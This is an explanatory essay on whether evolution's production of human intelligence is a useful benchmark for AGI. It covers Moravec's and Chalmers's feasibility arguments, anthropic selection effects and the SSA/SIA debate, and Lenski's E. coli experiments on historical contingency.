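# Is biological evolution's path to intelligence a good benchmark for artificial general intelligence?

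## What evolution did, and four ways to use it as a benchmark

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to do, or learn to do, a very wide range of cognitive tasks. Most definitions compare the machine with people. Biological evolution is relevant because no other known process has produced human-level intelligence without a designer, where "human-level" means matching people on the tasks people do. Researchers have therefore treated evolution as a benchmark. Some use it to argue that AGI is possible, others to estimate the resources it should require, to suggest how to build it, or to say what the finished machine should be like. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, find evolution used as a benchmark in the roboticist Hans Moravec's writing from 1976 onwards, and in a formal argument that the philosopher David Chalmers published in 2010.

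### A search with no goal

Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that leave more offspring become more common. *Understanding Natural Selection* (Gregory, 2009) divides it into two steps. First, mutations (copying errors in DNA) and the reshuffling of existing variants make individuals differ from one another. A mutation is no more likely to occur because it would help its carrier. Second, some individuals leave more offspring than others, and their inherited differences make this far from random. An oyster can release as many as 114 million eggs in one spawning, yet in a stable population only two offspring per pair, on average, survive to breed. A heritable trait that even slightly improves the odds of breeding will tend to become more common over many generations.

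Many writers call this process a search because it tries an enormous number of designs and keeps a few. The word is useful as long as readers don't take it to imply a goal. Selection cannot favour a trait for being useful a million years later. It depends on reproduction in the population's current environment, and the results need not be optimal. Biologists use "fitness" to mean reproductive output, not strength or cleverness.

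So evolution does not favor intelligence for its own sake. Shulman and Bostrom list some reasons a smarter animal may leave fewer descendants: a better brain can use more energy and take longer to mature, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that bred guppies for large or small brains relative to body size. After two generations, the large-brained females were better at learning which number of symbols marked the food. They also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. Two other biologists, Healy and Rowe, disputed whether the learning test measured cognition, and Kotrschal and colleagues answered them point by point. The reduced number of offspring is the result that matters here.

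People did the selecting in that experiment, whereas Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018) studied natural selection in the English countryside in *The quick are the dead*. They raised pheasant chicks, taught them where to find mealworms, then switched the rule and recorded how quickly each chick unlearned the old one. After release, the chicks that had been slower to unlearn it were more likely to reach four months of age. This is a correlation in 154 birds of one species, and most earlier studies of the kind (on ants, mice and magpies, among others) linked better performance to greater success. Selection therefore often favours cleverness, but only when cleverness improves survival or reproduction.

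### From nerve nets to people

Life had existed for roughly three billion years before anything had a nervous system. Bennett (2021), in *Five Breakthroughs*, dates the first neurons to around 600 million years ago, in animals that had a diffuse net of nerve cells and no brain, like sea anemones today. Budd (2015), in *Early animal evolution and the origins of nervous systems*, notes that researchers disagree about the timing and argues for the late Ediacaran, just before the Cambrian period. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* also favours the late Ediacaran and dates the start of the Cambrian to about 539 million years ago.

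The first brains belonged to bilaterians, the animals with a left and a right side, whose descendants include insects, fish and people. The Cambrian explosion followed, a burst of new animal forms that *Moving and sensing without input and output* dates to about 530 to 515 million years ago. The fossil record from then on contains animals with brains, eyes and limbs.

For what happened next inside the skull, Bennett offers a model in which each stage added one broad ability:

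- Early bilaterians could steer, turning towards things that were good for them and away from things that were bad.
- Early vertebrates could learn by trial and error which actions brought reward.
- Early mammals had a new six-layered structure, the neocortex, and could play out an action in the head before taking it. Marsupials, which share several areas of the neocortex with us, split from our line over 150 million years ago, so the structure must be at least that old.
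- Early primates could model what another animal knew or wanted.
- Humans added language.

Bennett calls this a first approximation, and much of it is hypothesis, since fossils preserve very little about behaviour. The recent dates are firmer. According to the Natural History Museum in London, the last ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees lived between six and nine million years ago, the genus *Homo* appeared around 2.5 million years ago, and the oldest known remains of *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old. By these dates, our species has existed for about 0.05 per cent of the time since the first neurons.

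The story looks like a ladder with people at the top because Bennett deliberately traces a single lineage backwards from humans. Other lineages evolved in different directions or changed little. Sea anemones, for example, still have no brain and remain abundant.

### Changing a genome and learning in a lifetime

This history involves two different kinds of change, learning within a lifetime and evolution over generations, and much confusion about evolution and AI comes from mixing them up. As Gregory puts it, "Organisms do not evolve; populations evolve." Suppose a simple worm feels pain whenever it meets light. The connections between its neurons shift, and it learns to avoid light. Its genome stays the same, and its offspring will start life without the lesson. They inherit a nervous system that can learn such lessons, and that inheritance changes only over generations, as variants of it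 leave more or fewer descendants.

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a neural network. That means it is a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers start the weights at random values, so at first the output is gibberish. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network works through a very large body of mostly human text and predicts what comes next at each point. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm calculates which small adjustment to each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Mutation involves no such calculation. The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Developers then usually fix the weights and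 release the model. It can use what a user types during a conversation, but the conversation doesn't change the weights.

In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy stresses how differently language models and animals are shaped. Natural selection shaped animals in a dangerous physical world where failing at almost any task could mean death, and he thinks this pushed them towards broad competence. A language model is shaped mostly by imitating human text, and to a lesser extent by rewards on particular problems and the approval of users. He expects this to produce a different and more uneven mind. His short essay offers no measurements, so the contrast between the two processes is better supported than the prediction about minds.

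Training a model does not correspond well to either evolution or one lifetime of learning. Reinforcement learning looks like learning within a lifetime, and Bennett borrows the term from computer science to describe what early vertebrates could do. Pretraining is harder to place. It starts from random weights, so it has to supply both what a newborn animal gets from its genome and what the animal later learns from experience. But it usually trains a single network, with no population or generations, and it uses text written by people whose brains had already evolved.

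The question has large consequences for forecasting. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo quotes a writer who sees a central disagreement about how to reach very powerful AI. One camp thinks that big networks with random starting weights will be enough, given enough training. The other thinks that builders will have to hand-design much of the structure that brains have from birth. Someone in the first camp may use the brain activity in a single human lifetime to estimate how much training is needed. Someone who thinks that engineers must first rediscover what evolution put into the genome will count the brain activity of our ancestors over hundreds of millions of years, which is vastly more.

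### Four meanings of "benchmark"

People who use evolution as a benchmark for AGI may mean any of four things, each of which depends on a different premise.

- Evolution can serve as proof that intelligence can be produced at all. This needs the premise that human intelligence arose from ordinary physical causes, and that none of those causes is out of reach for a machine. To conclude that engineers will succeed soon takes more, namely premises about how hard the job was for evolution and how engineers compare with it.
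- It can serve as a measure of how hard or costly the job is. Here the premise is that what happened on Earth was fairly typical, and not a freak success after failures on countless other planets. One also needs some way to convert the work of evolution into units that engineers pay in, such as computation, and some idea of how much of that work they can skip. A good part of it went into things like immune systems.
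- It can serve as a model of the process to follow. Someone who recommends breeding AI systems in large competing populations needs to believe that variation and selection have some advantage that other methods lack, or at least that no easier road is open. The bare fact that humans evolved does not establish this. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it makes artificial evolution one way to produce intelligence, without making it the only way or the easiest.
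- Its product, the human mind, can serve as the standard for the finished machine. This requires that the human mind be a good thing to aim at: general enough, well enough designed, or safe enough that likeness to it counts as success. What "general" means is itself in dispute.

A person can accept one of these uses and reject the rest without contradiction. Kokotajlo, for instance, treats the brain as a reason to think that machines can reach human level and as weak evidence about how much computing that takes, but denies that engineers must reproduce the brain's complexity or efficiency.

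### What birds did and did not tell the builders of aircraft

The standard example is powered flight. Moravec wrote in 1976 that birds, bats and insects "clearly demonstrated the possibility before our culture mastered it." This is hard to fault as a proof of physical possibility, because birds are heavier than air and they fly. Bennett (2021), in *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, notes that flight evolved independently several times, and that the front legs of both birds and bats evolved into wings.

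No one in the nineteenth century could tell from this what a flying machine would cost or when it would arrive. Kokotajlo imagines a sceptic of the period who reasons that evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, so human builders would need a very long time too. The sceptic would have been badly wrong. But Kokotajlo thinks the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle would have been a rather good guide. He guessed that powered flight would have come shortly after engines matched that ratio, then looked up the engine of the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft and found it close. A research assistant later collected figures for other engines of the era, and the trend reached the level of bird muscle at about the time the first aircraft flew. Kokotajlo takes this to mean that engine progress determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, while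 ingenuity determined who invented it.

He picked the variable before he saw the data, which strengthens his case. But the case covers only one technology, he already knew its date, and he describes the dataset as incomplete. He himself calls it weak evidence about AI. The successful number came from muscle power, which is a property of the finished bird and doesn't measure how much evolution it took to produce birds. The sceptic went wrong by using that long process as the measure.

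The inventors of the aeroplane learned from birds without copying the evolutionary process that produced them. The online essay *Brains, planes, blimps and algorithms* recounts how the Wright brothers studied birds, worked with simple models of lift, tested the models in wind tunnels and built gliders from what they found. Their work involved plenty of trial and error, which slightly resembled variation and selection, but they had a goal and used the results of each trial to choose the next.

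The bird was also the wrong standard for the finished machine. Aircraft use fixed wings and propellers instead of flapping. They are far less energy-efficient than birds, and most need a runway. Kokotajlo remarks that a bird as wasteful as an aeroplane would probably die quickly. Aeroplanes are still useful because people wanted to carry passengers and cargo over long distances, which no bird evolved to do. Scoring early aircraft on flapping, perching and energy efficiency would have penalised them for lacking things their builders didn't need.

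Aircraft builders had an easier task in one respect, because anyone watching could see whether the machine had left the ground and stayed up. General intelligence has no test so plain, which is partly why AI researchers so often return to comparing their machines with people.

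## The argument that evolution shows AI is feasible

Birds show that flight is physically possible, and human brains show the same for intelligence. Moravec and Chalmers made the stronger argument that because evolution produced intelligence, people will probably be able to build it too.

### Evolution and engineers as designers

In the mid-1970s, computers could play chess at a good amateur level and do symbolic algebra, but they were very poor at seeing, hearing and common sense. Moravec (1976) nevertheless argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that intelligence is easier to build than people tended to assume.

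Moravec starts with how any designer has to search. The number of ways to combine parts grows exponentially with the number of parts, so trying them all is hopeless for anything complicated. Finding good subassemblies first and then combining those is much quicker. To illustrate with invented numbers, a device with twenty parts and ten options for each has 10^20 possible designs, but searching for five subassemblies of four parts each takes only 50,000 trials, plus the work of fitting them together. Moravec thought that evolution had worked this way, building amino acids into proteins, then cells, organs and animals, and that human technology does too.

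Since both designers face the same constraints, he thought we could learn about each from the other. If a device is too difficult for our technology to build, we should not expect to find it in nature. And if something has evolved, designing an equally good one "is not an impossibly difficult task". He added that octopuses and squid evolved large brains independently of vertebrates, and that human culture develops new capabilities orders of magnitude faster than genes do.

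Building from subassemblies saves effort only if each part can be tested before the whole exists. For evolution, this means each intermediate animal has to survive and breed. The search is manageable if intelligence has useful intermediate stages all the way up. Otherwise, evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, and engineers could learn very little from its success.

Moravec also thought that the computers of his day were up to a million times too slow, that electronics could close the gap in ten years, and that human equivalence might follow by the next decade. This did not happen. He still made the general case in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). There he proposed following evolution's small steps, and he expected the journey to be "much easier the second time around" because the history of vertebrate nervous systems provides a guide.

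### Chalmers's two premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries, a timeframe Chalmers chose to be conservative. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

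He supports premise 2 by arguing that evolution has no intelligence or foresight. If a process can produce something without thinking, people should in principle be able to produce it much faster by thinking. He mentions the objections that evolution may have had supernatural help, depended on a history too complex for us to duplicate, or needed an enormous amount of luck. To deal with them, he inserts the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises, so that premise 1 becomes the claim that evolution produced intelligence by ordinary means.

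The new wording makes premise 2 easier to accept. But as Chalmers notes, someone who suspects that intelligence evolved through extraordinary luck will now deny premise 1 instead. The change clarifies where the disagreement lies but doesn't settle it.

### Two versions with a shared premise

Shulman and Bostrom noticed that there are two quite different ways to get from evolution to engineers. They call one of them the argument from problem difficulty:

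1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

This version of the argument does not specify a method. Its claim is that evolution's success suggests good designs for intelligence are common enough that some competent search will find one.

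The other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, keeps premises 1 and 2 but specifies a method. An evolutionary (or genetic) algorithm is a program that repeatedly scores many candidate designs and makes varied copies of the best. This version replaces premises 3 and 4 with the assumption that computers will soon be fast enough to apply as much selection as natural selection did in our evolutionary past. Engineers could then produce intelligence by running the process again.

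The assumption about computers is a weak point. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that even another century of computing progress at the historical rate would not be enough to straightforwardly simulate all the nervous systems involved. Engineers could avoid many of nature's inefficiencies, but they doubted that the savings would be large enough. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy reviewed the field and observed that researchers were not evolving non-trivial software from scratch without human intervention. He concluded that the problem's computational complexity was the obstacle.

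Both versions depend on premise 2. If evolution succeeded only by an absurd fluke, the argument from problem difficulty gives no reason to think the problem is tractable. The evolutionary-algorithms version has the same weakness, because engineers might have to simulate evolution on a vast number of planets before one run produced anything intelligent.

### Why success on Earth may prove little

Premise 2 is not obvious, because we could not have observed evolution failing to produce intelligence. Its success on the only planet where we know it has occurred therefore doesn't rule out that the task was very hard. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* gives ancestry as an example. Each of us has an unbroken line of ancestors going back to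 the earliest microbes, through at least five mass extinctions, although 99.9 per cent of all species have died out. We can't conclude from our own family trees that lineages usually survive, because the lineages that died out have no living members to observe them.

Shulman and Bostrom apply this to intelligence by comparing two extreme hypotheses. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. Under "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are rare and there is no smooth path, so only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000 develops it. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, even if life on nearly every other planet never got past microbes.

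The same worry doesn't apply to most traits. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its presence here is good evidence that it isn't. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved no matter how hard it was to evolve.

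The strength of this objection depends on the size of the universe. If only a thousand planets had life, Hard Intelligence would make it nearly certain that none of them produced intelligent life, so the existence of any intelligent life would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. The objection has its full force only if there are so many planets that some civilisations arise even when the chance on each is tiny, as in an infinite universe.

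### God's Coin Toss

So what should we conclude from our own existence? Philosophers disagree, and the disagreement matters a great deal here. The two leading proposals are these:

- The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA): you should reason as if you were a random draw from everyone in your reference class, which is the group of observers you count yourself among, such as "humans" or "intelligent beings".
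- The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA): you should also treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which there are many observers, other things being equal.

Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. No one can see into another room. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this, and later learn that your room number is between 1 and 10. How did the coin land?

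Under SSA, waking up gives you no evidence about the coin, because everyone in the reference class wakes up in a room however it landed. Heads and tails each keep a probability of one half. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms changes those probabilities. Given heads, you were certain to be in one of them. Given tails, the chance was 1 per cent, because only 10 people in 1,000 are. Heads is therefore a hundred times as likely as tails, and its probability is 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

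Under SIA, you multiply the probability of each outcome by the number of people who would be in your situation. Before you know your room number, heads gets ½ × 10 = 5 and tails gets ½ × 1,000 = 500, so tails is a hundred times as likely. Once you know you are in one of the first ten rooms, ten people would be in your situation either way, so heads and tails both get ½ × 10 = 5 and are equally likely.

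| What you know | Probability of heads under SSA | Probability of heads under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| You woke up in some room | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| Your room is one of the first ten | 100/101 | 1/2 |

The SSA answer depends on the choice of reference class. If you count only people in rooms 1 to 10, all of them share your situation under both outcomes, and SSA also gives one half. It isn't obvious which class is right, which is a long-standing objection to SSA. With SIA the choice doesn't matter, because a wider class gains weight for having more observers and loses exactly as much because you are a smaller part of it.

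### What the coin toss implies for intelligence

Finding that intelligence evolved on our planet is like waking up without seeing the room number. In this analogy, Non-hard Intelligence corresponds to the coin landing tails, which produces many observers, and Hard Intelligence corresponds to heads.

Under SSA with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, our existence alone does not support Premise 2. Every member of that class comes from a planet where evolution produced intelligence, whichever hypothesis is true, so someone who started out undecided should stay undecided.

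SSA does let us learn from traits that observers could have evolved without. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers like us. As with the room number, seeing that Earth has echolocation makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first. Similar reasoning applies to convergent evolution (the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages) and to the timing of major transitions. Shulman and Bostrom think that such evidence gives premise 2 mixed and perhaps moderate support under SSA.

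Suppose most planets with life produce intelligence if Non-hard Intelligence is true, but only one in 10^1000 does if Hard Intelligence is true. There are then about 10^1000 times as many observers under Non-hard Intelligence, so according to SIA, a person who started at even odds should now favour it by about 10^1000 to one. Even if all the biological evidence together favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion (10^24) to one, the odds would still be 10^976 to one in favour of Non-hard Intelligence, so no fossil or experiment could realistically change the conclusion.

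SIA favours hypotheses on which more observers see what we see, which is a planet that took 4.5 billion years to produce us and a sky with no sign of aliens. It therefore doesn't favour the easiest evolution imaginable. If intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere, fewer observers would evolve as late as we did, and aliens might have settled the Earth before we could evolve. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not with it arising on only one planet in 10^1000.

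### Is that too good to be true?

Many people are suspicious of drawing such strong conclusions about biology from so little biological evidence. Bostrom's best-known illustration is the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have two equally well-supported theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them, but the philosopher tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely to be right. Under SIA the philosopher is correct, which strikes most people as absurd. Shulman and Bostrom mention a more extreme result, that if you give any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, you must be certain of it after applying SIA.

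Defenders of SIA reply that SSA has consequences at least as hard to accept. Under SSA, people who regard themselves as a random draw from all humans who will ever live should conclude that humanity probably won't last long or grow very large, since otherwise they would be surprisingly early. This is the Doomsday Argument, which uses the same arithmetic as the coin toss, with birth order in place of the room number. SIA cancels this inference, just as it restores even odds in the coin toss. Some philosophers would rather accept the Presumptuous Philosopher's reasoning than that kind of inference about the future.

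The strongest support for premise 2 is therefore only as secure as the contested principle it rests on. The reasonable response to the dispute is to put some weight on both assumptions. Doing so should make someone more confident that intelligence was not absurdly hard to evolve, but nowhere near as confident as 10^976 to one.

Chalmers responded to this objection in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He was fairly sympathetic to SIA and agreed that the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. But he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role because he thought selection effects and the complexity of evolutionary history raised enough doubts about it. His main argument for AI is now based on brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, and that within centuries we should be able to simulate it closely enough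 to reproduce its behaviour. That argument has its own difficulties, but it doesn't depend on how likely the human brain was to evolve, since billions of brains now exist to be studied.

### From evolution's success to the engineers'

Even if premise 2 is true and intelligence was not especially hard to evolve, it doesn't follow that engineers will manage to build it. Premise 3 says that what is non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for people. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this claim about people needs support from outside the evolutionary argument, which would otherwise assume what it sets out to prove. That support could come, for example, from the record of AI research or the general growth of human problem-solving.

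They add that the argument is also of no use to someone who thinks engineers will soon solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution, because that person doesn't need to know whether intelligence was one of them. The argument can only change the mind of someone who thinks engineers are about as good as evolution, or moderately better, and who is unsure how hard the problem is.

Engineers are probably better than evolution at some kinds of design. Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are relatively hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. People can plan and use theory, which evolution can't. He therefore treats evolution as an upper bound on the effort needed, because an intelligent search should find a design with less effort than a blind process, although the difference may vary from problem to problem.

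*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a file from the computer directory of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, makes a similar point. A designer can use some designs that evolution can't reach, so the fact that animals use nerve nets doesn't prove that machines must. McCarthy thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough, but he saw no guarantee that the ideas then current would get there even with a billion times the processing power. He thought a new idea might be missing, and the evolutionary argument gives no estimate of how long people take to find one.

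Evolution also had more time and resources than engineers have, as Shulman acknowledges. It could be better suited to problems whose solutions come from a huge number of small adjustments that no theory predicts. Moravec observed in 1976 that machines had the most trouble with the tasks people do most naturally, such as seeing and hearing. He blamed slow computers. But these abilities, which evolved early, had apparently proved difficult for engineers, while algebra, which no animal evolved to do, had proved manageable.

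The step to engineers therefore seems plausible over centuries, which is all Chalmers claimed, and much weaker over decades.

### Correcting the bound for luck

If evolution gives an upper bound on the computation needed for AGI, we should be able to estimate that bound. Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report, which forecasts AGI from the computation it might require, uses the total computation that evolution performed in the history of life as its most conservative estimate. The online discussion *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* asks whether selection effects make this bound worthless. Its opening post argues that if only one planet in a million produces intelligence with that much computation, we should multiply the figure by a million. Since we can't observe the failures, we don't know the right multiplier, and it could be arbitrarily large.

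One reply is that the multiplier is too large. Four billion years of evolution on each of a million planets would be less useful than evolution on one planet for a million times as long, because evolution on one planet can't build on what evolved on another. So a correction for luck, expressed as extra time on a single planet, should be much smaller than a factor of a million.

The opening post then calculates how much smaller, using a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which intelligence requires a number of hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. If there are N hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is roughly proportional to T^N, as long as that chance is small. With ten hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2^10, or about a thousand.

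Hanson's estimates suggest that a planet has about one chance in 10^20 of producing a civilisation like ours in ten billion years. Raising this to roughly even odds means multiplying the chance by 10^20, which would take 10^(20/N) times as long, where N is the number of hard steps. For ten hard steps this is a factor of 100, which is small next to the other uncertainties in such estimates. For two it is ten billion, and for one it is 10^20.

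The calculation shows that the correction can be modest, but the result depends on both inputs. The T^N rule also breaks down as the chance approaches one, so the factors are rough. The figure of one in 10^20 comes from a model of how far apart expanding civilisations are. If we use one in 10^1000 instead, as under Hard Intelligence, the factor is 10^100 even with ten hard steps. The calculation therefore can't refute Hard Intelligence, because it assumes that intelligence required far less luck.

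The effect of luck on the argument also depends on which step was improbable. The same discussion raises the possibility that it was the origin of life. In that case the argument would need no correction for luck, since engineers already have working computers and don't have to repeat that step. If the improbable step was the one from apes to humans, the argument would need correcting, because that step produced the kind of intelligence engineers are trying to build.

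### What the argument is worth now

Shulman divides the evidence about when AI will arrive into two kinds: how good we are at solving AI problems, and how many hard problems there are to solve. Evolution is evidence of the second kind, and it mattered a lot when there was little evidence about how good we are at solving the problems. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult.

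Anyone can now test whether a language model can write a program or solve a mathematical problem. If it can, we don't need evidence from evolution that machines can do the task. Measured progress is also more useful for forecasting than the fact that evolution once succeeded. One participant in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* dismisses estimates based on evolution's total computation because they would never have led anyone to expect the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Another replies that the total is an upper bound, not a best guess. This is a fair defence, but it means the figure is little help in predicting when to expect results.

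The argument is still useful for abilities that machines don't have yet. A failed test shows only that one system lacks an ability, but a sceptic may want to conclude that no machine will ever have it. Human brains are as good a reply as they were in 1976, and using them to show only that an ability is possible requires neither SSA nor SIA.

Progress in AI also gives us a new way to test premise 2. According to Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them. If fairly simple training methods keep producing more capable systems as they get more computation, that is evidence against Hard Intelligence. The selection effect doesn't bias this evidence, because we would be here to see the result whether or not the training worked. But language models train on human writing, so their success may reflect how much easier intelligence is to find once someone else has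 found it, more than how hard it is to find from scratch.

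## Whether human-level intelligence was a likely or a lucky outcome

Anyone who rejects the Self-Indication Assumption needs biological evidence that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Biologists can look for this evidence by rerunning evolution on a small scale, by studying intelligent animals only distantly related to humans, and by checking when the major evolutionary transitions happened.

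### Gould's tape

In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked readers to imagine rewinding the history of life to some distant point, erasing everything since, and letting it run again. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, a paper on bacterial evolution, opens by quoting his prediction that any replay would follow "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken". Gould called this contingency. An outcome is contingent if it depends on accidents of history, so a rerun could well have ended differently.

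*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* describes one way that genes can produce contingency. Some mutations help only in a genome that already contains certain others. Biologists call this epistasis, and it means that early accidents can determine which later changes are useful.

Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, thinks that most problems in nature have few good solutions and that evolution keeps arriving at them. His evidence is convergent evolution. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that image-forming eyes evolved about 40 separate times. Conway Morris gives examples from microbes in *Evolution* (2010). Bacteria and archaea, the two groups of cells without a nucleus, independently evolved rotating tails for swimming and adapted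 to scalding water and to brine.

The two men can disagree about the same animals because the answer depends on how finely one describes the outcome. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, compare the woodpecker with the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar that evolved the same way of life with different anatomy. Both find grubs in dead wood, dig through to them and pull them out, but the woodpecker uses its beak, while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long thin finger.

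For AGI, it matters only how likely evolution was to produce human-level intelligence in any species. Gould could be right that a rerun would contain no humans, but that would make no difference to engineers if some other species had become as intelligent by a different route. Mills and colleagues think that something like us was fairly likely to evolve, but they say that *Homo sapiens* in particular was not inevitable.

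### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Researchers can rerun evolution in bacteria, though not in animals. In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* to study the role of contingency in evolution, according to *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008). Every day the laboratory moves one hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. Every 500 generations it freezes a sample of each population. Because the bacteria survive freezing, researchers can later revive any frozen sample and let it evolve again.

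The liquid also contains about twelve times as much citrate as glucose. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces this to a 1950 recipe for a different kind of experiment, which later laboratories kept using although they didn't need the extra citrate. *E. coli* can't grow on citrate when oxygen is present, so this large supply of food went unused in all twelve flasks for more than 30,000 generations.

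By generation 31,500, some bacteria in one population could use citrate, though very weakly. By generation 33,000, their improved descendants were taking over and the population had grown several-fold. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) identified the key mutation in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and put one copy of this gene next to a promoter, a piece of DNA that switches on the gene beside it, that works when oxygen is present.

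To test whether citrate use came from a single, very rare mutation that could have happened at any time, Lenski's group restarted evolution from 270 frozen clones, each grown from a single cell, taken from throughout the population's history. Seventeen new citrate users appeared, all descended from clones of generation 20,000 or later. As National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* explains, a single rare mutation should have been as likely to appear in the early samples as in the late ones.

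The family tree suggests that at least two earlier changes mattered. By generation 20,000 the population had split into three long-lived branches. Among the clones that the researchers could place on the tree, 8 of 37 from the branch that eventually succeeded produced citrate users, compared with 4 of 152 from the other two. Blount and colleagues call this groundwork "potentiation", and it looks like what Gould had in mind.

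### The same trait in a few weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, doubted that the trait needed such a long evolutionary history. They either gave the bacteria citrate as their only food, or added a little glucose or glycerol and waited a week between transfers instead of a day. This produced 46 independent citrate users. The first mutations appeared in as few as 12 generations, and efficient use of citrate evolved in fewer than 100. Mutations of the same kind as in Lenski's flask gave the bacteria extra copies of the transporter gene and then a new promoter.

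They concluded that the conditions of Lenski's experiment had made the trait rare. A cell that uses citrate poorly benefits only after the glucose runs out, and Lenski transferred the cells to new flasks too soon after that for the ability to help much. Cells also export succinate, another useful substance, when they take in citrate, and Lenski's starting strain has a defective gene, so it needs a further mutation to get the succinate back. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), Minnich and Hovde, two of the three researchers, predict that all twelve populations would probably have become citrate users quickly if Lenski had chosen the other common laboratory strain. Their short experiments suggest this, but they have not run the long one. With Lenski's strain, their method quickly produced weak citrate users but no efficient ones.

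Leon and colleagues inserted the activated transporter gene into the original ancestor and into 23 strains from later in the successful population's history. In the ancestor it seemed to give an advantage of about 1 per cent, close to the smallest difference they could measure. It was harmful in 11 of the 23 later strains, and in five of those it cut competitive fitness by more than 20 per cent. So the first step towards using citrate was probably available from the beginning. The population then evolved in ways that made this step harmful, until later changes made it beneficial again. Competition also mattered, because a lineage with a 1 or 2 per cent advantage tended to lose to its neighbours before it could improve, while mutations with large benefits were still common.

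The two sides still disagree about whether the fast experiments are relevant to the slow one. To the extent that their results are about different questions, I don't think they conflict.

The population's history made a large difference in Lenski's conditions, but the trait appeared repeatedly in conditions that directly rewarded citrate use. The trait's rarity in Lenski's experiment, one flask in twelve after fifteen years, therefore reflects how poorly the daily routine suited citrate users at least as much as how difficult the trait was to evolve.

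We can't estimate how likely minds were to evolve from experiments on bacteria. Citrate use took a handful of mutations, and the crucial gene already existed. Minnich and Hovde put the number of cells that Lenski's population went through at about 10^14, around a thousand times the number of humans who have ever lived. A large brain involves far more genes, and whether it is an advantage depends on diet, lifespan and parental care, none of which has a counterpart in a flask. The experiments do show that a trait can evolve very rarely under one regime of selection and routinely under another, which we couldn't learn by looking only at the rare success.

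### Clever animals on other branches

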